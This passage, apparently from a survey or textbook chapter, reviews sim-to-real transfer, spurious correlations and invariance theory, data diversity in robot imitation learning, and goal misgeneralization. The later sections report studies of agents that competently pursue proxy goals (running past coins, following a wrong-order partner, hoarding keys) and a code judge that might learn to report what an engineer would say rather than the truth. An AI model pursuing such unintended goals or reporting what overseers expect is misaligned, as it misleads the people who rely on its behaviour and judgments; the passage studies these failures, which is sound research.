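The system worked, but it is unclear how much each ingredient contributed. When Xue and colleagues removed visual randomization, success fell by 35%. They ran that test in simulation with every kind of visual variation switched on, which favours policies trained on the same variation. For the hand, they show that simulated finger movements matched real ones much better after fitting, but they did not train a policy without the fitting to see how many more objects it would drop.

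### When a less detailed simulator did better

More detailed physics can also make transfer worse. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) used two kinds of simulator to train policies that guide legged robots through unfamiliar buildings with a depth camera. One computed the joint torques and foot contacts 240 times a second. The other ignored the legs and, once a second, moved the robot straight to where its speed command would take it.

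Each policy controlled a real Spot robot on five routes through a furnished lobby. The policy from the simple simulator reached the goal every time, while the one from the detailed simulator succeeded in 20 to 60% of attempts.

Speed explains part of the result, since the simple simulator produced ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The policies trained with detailed simulation also seem to have depended on their own simulator's physics. For another robot, the A1, a policy trained with detailed physics in one simulator succeeded 49.8% of the time there and 22.3% in a second simulator, although both used the same physics engine.

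The detailed simulator was not an accurate model of Spot. The team could not reproduce the manufacturer's proprietary leg controller, so they used a different one in simulation. For the simulated tests, they also replaced the leg controller used in training with a better one, so even policies trained in the detailed simulator faced unfamiliar movement. The study is therefore strong evidence against simulating details that are both slow to simulate and inaccurate, but weaker evidence against accurate simulation. Truong and colleagues recommend adding a simple model of the body's movement errors, fitted to a small amount of real data.

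Matching the robot's overall movement can also be the wrong goal. Suppose a simulator allows only one friction value, but a real object has friction of 0.2 when it slides slowly and 0.4 when it slides fast. Fitting all the recordings equally might give 0.3. If the task only requires slow pushes, 0.2 will produce a better policy, even though it fits all the recordings together less well.

*AdaptSim* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the simulator according to how well the policy does its task. It first uses reinforcement learning in simulation to learn how to change the parameter distribution in response to a policy's performance. It then applies the learned rule to a real robot over several rounds of trials and retraining. In simulated and real manipulation tasks, AdaptSim used about half as much real data as parameter fitting and training directly in the target environment. Its final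 performance was one to three times theirs, depending on the task, so at the low end it did not improve on them.

### What accuracy costs

These studies used modest amounts of real data. FADA used about two minutes per task, and World Translation used 20 minutes. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapted a learned simulator for a small camera-guided wheeled robot with about 17 minutes of driving. But each of these figures depends on the robot already moving well enough to produce useful recordings.

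Sensors can be a bigger obstacle. ASAP and SPI-Active both need motion capture to record where the body is, so their data must be collected in a space with suitable cameras. The actuator network needs only joint measurements, and FADA uses the robot's own sensors.

Fast movements also strain the hardware. During development of the throwing robot, the arm broke at two links and bent slightly at a third. Fey and colleagues reinforced it with metal supports and then had to update the masses and inertias in the simulator. Sobanbabu and colleagues ran their second stage only on the four-legged robot and list safety among the difficulties of extending it to humanoids.

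A fitted model can also go out of date. Xue and colleagues found that camera positions differ between G1 robots and can drift over time on the same robot. Tan and colleagues note that motors weaken with wear and battery voltage depends on charge. Each team randomized the properties it described because a single measurement would not have stayed correct.

In simulation, Xie and colleagues used FADA to adapt a T1 to a 10 kg payload, then tested it with other payloads. At 5 and 15 kg, the adapted model kept about 90% of the benefit of adapting to that exact payload. At 20 kg, its error was 1.60, compared with 1.28 after adapting at 20 kg and 2.44 without adaptation. Small data sets also limit how much of a model can safely change. FADA trains a small set of added weights. When the team updated the whole inverse dynamics model instead, errors on three simulated tasks were 10 to 29% higher than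 those of the unadapted policy.

### Where each approach did better

Measuring parameters worked best in tasks that needed precision, such as jumping a set distance, as long as the recordings showed the effects of the properties the task depended on. Without such recordings, wide randomization could work better, as it did in the tilting task. When the simulator's motor equation was wrong, fitting the existing parameters was not enough. Minitaur needed a new equation, and the throwing arm needed a learned correction.

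Randomization was the better choice for properties that vary between robots or from day to day, such as battery charge, lighting and camera position. Randomizing around measured values was also useful, with wider ranges for properties the team knew less well. Removing physical detail worked best when an existing controller handled the legs and the policy only had to choose a route.

The randomization baselines in these studies mainly varied named parameters, sometimes adding random pushes or torques. None used the random disturbance functions that helped the humanoid TOCABI without being fitted to data. Those functions might close some of the gap with much less effort, but nobody has yet tested them on hardware against a correction learned from the same robot.

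## Why does variety in the wrong factors fail to help?

Even thousands of training environments may differ only in ways unrelated to the mistake a policy eventually makes. Two factors may also change together across the environments, so that training gives no sign of which one matters.

### When a cue and the answer always agree

Recall the walking robot whose charging dock always stands against the brightest wall. Suppose each room has four walls, and count the rooms where "walk to the dock" and "walk to the brightest wall" lead to different ones:

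| Training rooms | What varies | Rooms where the rules differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Floor, slope and robot mass | 0 |
| 10,000 | Floor, slope and robot mass | 0 |
| 10 | The dock's wall, independently of the lighting | 7.5 on average |

In the last row, the chance that the rules agree in all ten rooms is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. This holds only if the positions of the light and the dock vary independently. If the designer lit a different wall in each room but always put the dock beneath the light, both factors would vary but the rules would never differ.

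A cue can also mislead without being perfect. If the dock is at the brightest wall in 90% of rooms in every training building, brightness looks equally dependable in all of them. If the figure is 90% in one building and 50% in another, a training method can use the difference to detect that brightness is unreliable.

### How many environments does invariance training need?

Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and others proposed in 2019, tries to use such changes. It looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this succeeds. They studied a classifier that predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from two groups of features:

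z_c ~ N(yμ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e² I).

N(m, s² I) is a bell-shaped distribution with mean m and variance s² in each direction. The reliable features z_c relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The mean and variance of the misleading features z_e depend on the environment. The classifier receives a mixture of the two groups of features.

The main theorem assumes that the mixture is linear, each environment supplies unlimited data, each example is labeled with its environment, and training finds the best solution. If there are more environments than misleading features, the method uses none of those features, unless the environments are arranged in a special way. If there are no more environments than misleading features, and the environments' means are linearly independent, the best solution relies on misleading features and has a lower training error than the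 classifier that uses none of them.

An invented case with two misleading features, each with a variance of 1, shows why. These are the average values when the label is +1:

| Environment | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Each feature changes between A and B, but their sum predicts the label equally well in both, so the method relies on the sum. In a new environment where both averages are negative, the sum would point to the wrong label. Adding environment C does not help because it lies halfway between A and B, but adding D does because the sum no longer predicts the label there. In general, each environment places one condition on the weights of the misleading features, and d_e conditions are not enough to force d_e weights to zero.

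The outlook is worse when features are mixed in non-linear ways, as they are in camera images. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only reliable features on almost all training examples and every feature elsewhere. It incurs almost no penalty in training. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary classifier, and if the misleading features now correlate with the opposite labels, it gets nearly every example wrong. The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it.

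### What later theory changed

The threshold in the linear theorem depends on the method. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, kept the same linear model and needed only two environments, provided that the variance of the misleading features differs between them. If matrices A and B describe how the reliable and misleading features enter the observation, its covariance for a given label is

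σ_c² AAᵀ + σ_e² BBᵀ.

Subtracting one environment's covariance from the other's cancels the first term and leaves a multiple of BBᵀ, which identifies every direction that the misleading features affect. The classifier can then use only the remaining directions. This works because all the misleading features share one variance, which differs between the environments. If half of them had the same variance in both environments, the subtraction would miss that half. Their method based on averages still needs d_e + 1 environments, as does the version for predicting continuous quantities that Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023) give in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) proves that the number of environments needed can grow more slowly than the number of misleading features, but under what it calls "fairly special assumptions".

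Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure directly how much environments differ. Their quantity γ is roughly the largest shift in a misleading feature between any two environments. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the reliable features. Otherwise, in one version of their linear model, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

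k(d−k) / (Eγ²),

where k of the d feature dimensions are reliable and E is the number of environments. Multiplying by E gives the total data required, and E cancels. Doubling the number of environments therefore leaves the total unchanged, while doubling the difference between them cuts it to a quarter.

The formula holds only if the environments differ along every misleading direction. The averages of E environments can differ in at most E−1 independent directions, which is why Rosenfeld and colleagues need more environments than misleading features. Even having that many environments does not guarantee that they differ along any misleading direction.

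Zhou and colleagues also show that a learner may fail even with enough data to identify the reliable feature. They construct cases with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds that feature but no fast algorithm can, assuming that a related search problem is hard.

### Irrelevant details in what an agent sees

These theorems concern classifiers, but agents that learn from rewards can fail in the same way. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with a reward for moving right. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent highlighted the on-screen timer and background objects such as clouds, which change as the agent advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

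When the team covered the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Results typically varied by about 40 between runs, so the improvement is probably real. But it is small compared with the gap to 5,000, so the scoreboard was at most one of several causes.

To isolate the effect, the team kept the physics of a control task fixed and varied only what the agent observed. One part of the observation encoded the situation the same way on every level, while another part encoded it differently on each. Either part is enough to solve a single level, so a controller can take 30% of its action from the first part and 70% from the second and still perform perfectly. On a new level, the encoding in the second part changes, so 70% of the action is wrong. In a linear version of the task, the gap between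 training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

More levels do help here, because every new level changes the misleading part. Song and colleagues hid the consistent part altogether to measure how many levels were too many for a network to memorize. In one task, a standard image-processing network could memorize 30 levels but not 50. A second network could memorize two but not five, and a larger version of the second could not memorize even two. The number of levels needed to prevent memorization therefore depends heavily on the network.

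In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) compared ways of varying an image's appearance. They trained a classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. They also trained agents on one level of CoinRun, a platform game, and tested them with new backgrounds. Their own method passes most training images through a small filter with random weights, redrawn at every iteration, so colours and textures keep changing while shapes remain recognizable.

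| Change to the training images | Dogs and cats, accuracy | CoinRun, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% |
| Greyscale | 71% | 27% |
| Blanked-out patches | 41% | 42% |
| Inverted colours | 47% | 38% |
| Adjusted brightness, contrast and saturation | 44% | 43% |
| Random filters | 84% | 78% |

When trained on unaltered images, the animal classifier scored 95% in training but did worse than guessing on the reversed test. Converting images to greyscale helped a great deal with the animals but not at all with the game. Blanking out patches added variety to both tasks but barely helped with the animals, because the rest of a bright dog is still bright. Each figure averages only three runs, but the advantage of random filters is far larger than the variation between runs.

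### More demonstrations or more places?

Robot studies can separate the effects of different kinds of variety because people choose what to record. The policies in these studies learn by copying recorded demonstrations instead of maximizing a reward. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes more than 40,000 demonstrations, recorded by people with hand-held grippers, and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In the two main tasks, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug or placed a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

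For each task, the team recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place, then with one object in each of 32 places, and finally in 32 places with a different object in each. They trained policies on subsets of these demonstrations and scored them from 0 to 1 in conditions absent from their training data. The score on new objects exceeded 0.8 with eight training objects and 0.9 with 32. Generalizing to new places was harder than generalizing to new objects.

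Extra demonstrations stopped helping after about 50 for each pair of place and object. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 pairs, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places but made almost no difference with 16 places. The team then trained policies for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, using 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations of each. Success rates across all four tasks ranged from 85% to 92.5% in eight new places with new objects.

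*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* compares datasets of equal size. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three samples from a collection of over a million recordings from one type of robot. Each sample contained a tenth of the data. They trained a policy on each sample, fine-tuned all three on the same four tasks, and scored them on real robots:

| How they chose the sample | Average score |
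|---|---|
| A tenth of the settings, such as a kitchen counter | 0.33 |
| The tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The broad sample did best even though fewer of its recordings contained the skills needed in the test (59%, compared with 71% in the sample of relevant tasks). With visual distractions, it led the sample with few settings by 0.13 and the sample with few tasks by 0.09. With new objects and surroundings, the leads were 0.13 and 0.08. Shi and colleagues conclude that variety in scenes matters more for robustness than variety in skills. That conclusion is less certain than the benefit of breadth, because the gap between the two leads is small in both tests and leaving out 90% of the settings probably removed many tasks too.

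Variety in robot bodies was not essential. The team compared a model trained on a single type of robot with one trained on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 types, including the simulated arm used in one of the tests. On that arm, the single-robot model did slightly worse after fine-tuning on 125 demonstrations per task, matched the other model at 250, and did better with more. On a different, real robot, the single-robot model scored 0.43 and the other scored 0.38. The two datasets also differ in quality and content, so the comparison does not show that variety in bodies does harm.

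### How variety can create a shortcut

Open X-Embodiment combines many smaller datasets, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that this structure lets a policy guess the task from how a scene looks. In a simulated scene, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

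They measure the link between the task u and an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera's viewpoint, with normalized mutual information:

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

H(u) is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the task, and I(u, v) is the average number saved by knowing the viewpoint. The result is 0 when viewpoint and task are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

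When ten equally common tasks are filmed from two viewpoints, five tasks from each, the measure of dependence between viewpoint and task is 0.46. The viewpoint narrows the task to five possibilities, and the policy needs the instruction to choose among them. If each task has its own viewpoint, there are five times as many viewpoints, but the measure rises to 1 and the policy can ignore the instruction. When Xing and colleagues made this change in simulation, a policy's success on new combinations of viewpoint and task fell to zero, but widening the range of viewpoints independently of the tasks helped.

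Place and object were just as strongly correlated in the water-pouring data, since each place had its own bottle. The correlation did no harm, probably because the task never changed. Recognizing the kitchen did not help a policy choose its actions, and the policy still had to find a bottle that could be anywhere on the table. A correlation between two factors creates a shortcut only when one of them helps predict the right action.

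Training data can break a shortcut without including every combination of factors. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, a large policy that follows written instructions, on a real robot arm, with one object filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75% and the policy stopped confusing the tasks, although the first two objects still appeared from only one viewpoint each. Each viewpoint now appeared with two tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction. Generating artificial images of each original scene from the other viewpoint raised success from 20% to 55%.

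### Other harmful variety

Differences between demonstrators can also do harm. If one person moves a cup 6 cm in the next second and another moves it 12 cm from the same position, the policy is trained on two conflicting movements for the same image. Shi and colleagues trained a second model to predict the typical speed for each image, then stretched or shortened the recorded movements to match. This kept movements slow where the task required it and preserved different routes to the goal. Removing the variation in speed from both training stages raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as using 2.5 times as much data in the first stage.

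Varying factors independently removes misleading correlations, but it can also remove useful ones. Solid cubes of the same material with sides of 10, 15 and 20 cm might weigh 1, 3.4 and 8 kg. A robot that has learned this relationship can use a cube's size to choose how hard to grip it before lifting. If the simulator draws size and mass independently, size carries no information about mass, and the policy learns to ignore it. The policy may then grip every cube as if it weighed 8 kg. This is one way the impossible combinations that Lee warns about in robotics lecture notes could teach a policy to ignore information it needs.

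### Finding the factor that matters

The most direct test is to change one factor and hold everything else fixed. Lee and colleagues changed only CoinRun's backgrounds, so that change must have caused the drop from 100% to 35%. The same approach works in training. Peng and colleagues fixed only the delay and kept randomizing everything else.

Training an agent on the suspected cue alone tests whether that cue is enough to earn a high training reward. It was enough for the Sonic agent that saw only the scoreboard, so an agent didn't need to use anything else on the screen to do well in training. This result did not show how much an agent with the full screen relied on the scoreboard, and covering the scoreboard was a better way to test that.

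Zhou and colleagues suggest a check that needs no new training. It calculates each feature's correlation with the correct answer in every environment, then subtracts the lowest value from the highest. If wall brightness has correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.88 with the dock's position, the spread is 0.02. Brightness may then be dependable, or it may be a misleading cue that stays correlated with the dock's position throughout the data. Adding more rooms of the same kind will not settle which. Checking features one at a time can also miss a combination, like the sum that stayed constant in environments A and B.

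Tests that change one factor at a time can also miss failures, because a robot might cope with dim light and with a moved camera but fail when both occur together. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* gives this as a reason to collect data in many real places, where lighting, clutter and backgrounds all change at once, instead of isolating each factor. That approach can produce a robust policy without showing which factor made it robust. Testing every combination would show this, but ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. Testing the normal setup, each single change and each pair of changes takes 56 tests.

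## How can an agent keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal?

When a misleading cue changes, a policy that relies on it may become useless, or it may still navigate, jump and dodge well but use those skills to reach the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports both outcomes for a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. During training, a partner bot sometimes showed it the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as well as before but followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties as it received them.

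The training reward was correct throughout, because the agent had earned points only for the right order. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, because the agent was competently pursuing an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the intended objective, and the reward that the agent appears to optimize its behavioural objective.

### Telling a goal from a fixed rule

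In the formula behind Langosco and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralization, an agent pursues some reward function R, while a device follows a fixed rule d that turns each observation into an action. The trajectory τ is the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. Averaging over all the candidates of each kind gives

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

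where η is the weight that each reward function or rule gets before anyone sees the behaviour. Pursuit of a reward is the better explanation if p_agent exceeds p_device on average over the policy's trajectories in the new environment. The same quantities indicate which goal fits best, because the probability of R given the trajectory is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid. Each square was a candidate goal, and each device's moves depended on the type of cell directly ahead.

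| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Heads for the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Heads for the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

Lower numbers mean a better explanation. When the policy heads for the goal's old position, the agent explanation is about 8 million times as likely as the device explanation. But the team constructed these trajectories to represent the categories, so this only shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to choose sensible weights. The team instead proposed a plausible proxy goal for each trained network and checked whether the behaviour fitted it.

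### What extra variety adds

Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it memorizes sequences of actions and fails elsewhere. There must also be a proxy goal that correlates with the reward during training but not later. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee goal misgeneralization, because the agent may still learn the intended goal.

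More varied training levels can therefore teach the agent skills without removing the proxy goal. As with the charging dock that always stands against the brightest wall, training gives evidence against the proxy only on levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour.

Training may favour the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because proxies may depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for their number of descendants but left them caring more about food and love. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it.

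### Coins, cheese and keys

The game agent that ran past misplaced coins was playing CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In a second experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. Both results held across several training runs.

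A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and an agent that collected them all and opened the chests it passed wasted little effort. The team then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. Collecting keys, the proxy goal, was a necessary step towards the reward, and the agent could achieve it more often than it could earn the reward.

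One trained system can contain two different proxies. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts the return and guides the actor's training. On 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's prediction was much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped at the peak. They conclude that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right one.

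The pattern also appears outside games and without rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then works out the answer. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before answering 8. Two rules fit all ten samples equally well, "ask only for what is missing" and "ask at least once, then answer". The prompt also included written instructions to give the value when all the variables are known, which favoured the first rule.

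Researchers designed most of these cases to produce the failure, so they don't show how common it is. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, because it came from a separate project on learning by imitation.

### How often would the agent reach the coin anyway?

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it on many levels, because a coin at a random position often lies in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin on 59.13% of them. A baseline that switched at random between moving right and moving diagonally right collected it on 55.50%, so the agent's collection rate alone doesn't show that it was pursuing the coin.

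Chance can't explain a difference of 3.63 percentage points over so many levels. Skill might explain it, because the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it probably survived longer than the baseline and passed more coins. Armstrong and colleagues also watched the agent play, and on one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

Testing the same agent with the coin visible and invisible removes differences in skill from the comparison. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports this test on a separately trained CoinRun agent, which earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent usually ran past the coin to the end, but less often than they would expect from a policy that could not see the coin. The coin may therefore have had some influence on that agent.

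A score also needs an upper reference point, since even an agent that pursues every coin will sometimes die on the way. Armstrong and colleagues offer 71.70%, the score of their own proprietary method, in which a person chooses between two candidate goals that the system has inferred. The standard agent's score was less than a quarter of the way from the baseline to 71.70%. An agent trained with rewards on randomly placed coins would give a better upper reference, but they don't report one.

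### Does an agent prefer colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line. If the designers wanted it to find lines, it had learned the wrong goal, apparently because it responded more to colour than to shape.

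Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more concrete explanation. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. In many of the original trials, the gem may have been the only object the agent could see. They fixed this with smaller mazes and redrawn objects, then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it encounters. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

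Most of the 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when the team replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. This seems to be because computers store images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. Against a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel can see a yellow gem but not a red line. Among another set of agents trained on black backgrounds, about as many preferred red lines to green ones as preferred green to red. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

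The apparent preference for colour was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of channel, which could change with the random seed. Rarer differences also appeared. Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A test of five training runs would almost certainly have missed it.

### Patterns across many agents

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, and looked for regularities across their training histories. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and 96 learned one goal and then trained on another. Brown and Young then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. The agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so they had not been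 required to choose consistently.

To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent picks A over B as

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

the formula used for chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means that the agent picks A 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means 76%. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This figure covers a larger collection of about 300 agents, some trained with a distracting object in the maze, and excludes near-ties.

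In Brown and Young's experiments, shape usually outweighed colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects. Crosses were the easiest feature to learn, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest influence. They used a different network and different images from those in the yellow-gem experiment, so neither result shows that agents generally prefer colour or shape.

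Agents also kept their early goals. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model. An object's value is the sum of weights for its features, and training raises the weights of the goal's features until its value reaches a target. Take a simplified version in which every feature learns at the same speed, all weights start at zero and the target is 1:

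| Training goals | Weight of red | Weight of diamond | Weight of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, a red cross already has a value of 0.5 at the start of the second stage because it is red. Training splits the missing 0.5 equally between red and cross, so the weight of cross reaches only 0.25. Nothing in the second stage lowers the weight of diamond, so the old preference remains.

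The full model allows features to be learned at different speeds and to affect one another. Its prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last training stage. A version that used both stages but ignored their order scored 0.153, so the order mattered much less than the earlier training itself. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and the seed made a large difference to Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, so the averages across many agents are more trustworthy than any single agent's preferences.

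### When training fits two goals equally well

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training condition. Suppose an environment is ambiguous in this way, and that in some new condition, every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly on the first. The paper proves that if a training method may produce any policy that is optimal in training, it may produce one that pursues the second goal in the new condition.

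*Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates the ambiguity with an assistant that learns a traveller's flight preferences from past bookings by weighting cost, number of stops and night travel. The traveller's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. The first three flights below come from a past booking, and the last two form an invented new choice.

| Flight | Traveller's score | Assistant's score |
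|---|---|---|
| Past: non-stop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Past: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New: non-stop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights lead to the same choice among the past options. But when the assistant chooses from the new options, it books an expensive night flight for a traveller who wanted a cheap daytime one. More bookings in which the traveller always chooses the non-stop flight may not correct the error, but a single booking in which they choose between two non-stop flights could.

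The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it concerns which policies training may produce, not which are likely. Real training methods tend to produce some policies over others that score equally well, as the preference for crosses shows. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that the failure remains possible even after the exact ambiguity is removed, if training only approximately maximizes average return.

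Sometimes designers can't supply the examples that would separate two goals. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If every training label is right, "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" always agree on the training data. They differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the engineer cannot label correctly.

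### Is a goal more than a description of behaviour?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same run fits all three. In another example, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Moving randomly gets it there as well as any other strategy, so whether it counts as pursuing the hole depends on how the researcher sets up the model. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. They mainly criticize a different formula from the one Langosco and colleagues use, but Langosco and colleagues' formula also depends on a chosen list of goals and weights.

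The idea of goal misgeneralization can still be useful even if much of this is true. *Goal Misgeneralization* counts a task as a system's goal if the system's behaviour accomplishes that task well in the setting at hand, whether or not the system has an internal goal or desire. Under this definition, saying that the CoinRun agent's goal is to move right is a prediction about new levels, and a test can prove it wrong. Letting the agent pass through the end wall was such a test, because it separated moving right from going to the wall, which had looked the same on ordinary levels. The objection is strongest where nobody has run a test that separates the possible goals. Some finer distinctions will always remain open, because any finite set of levels fits many goals.

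Evidence from inside networks suggests that a goal can sometimes be part of the network itself, as well as an observer's summary of its behavior. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that moves a mouse through mazes and identifies eleven channels, or grids of internal values, that tracked the location of the cheese. By editing these values, the researchers could send the mouse to a square they chose. On 13 × 13 mazes, their measure of the probability of the path to that square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 with all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to it.

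These channels affect where the mouse goes, but they may only hold information about where the cheese is, while other parts of the network determine whether the mouse heads for it. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a post about the same network, describes later channels that each stand for a direction to move. Following these channels led to the cheese when it was in the top right 5 × 5 squares, but they often still pointed to the top right when the cheese was elsewhere. If the earlier channels still tracked the cheese in those mazes, the error occurred when the network turned the cheese's location into a direction.

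*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network builds plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and it removes the last steps of a plan that runs into an obstacle. It therefore uses the marked squares directly when working out its moves.

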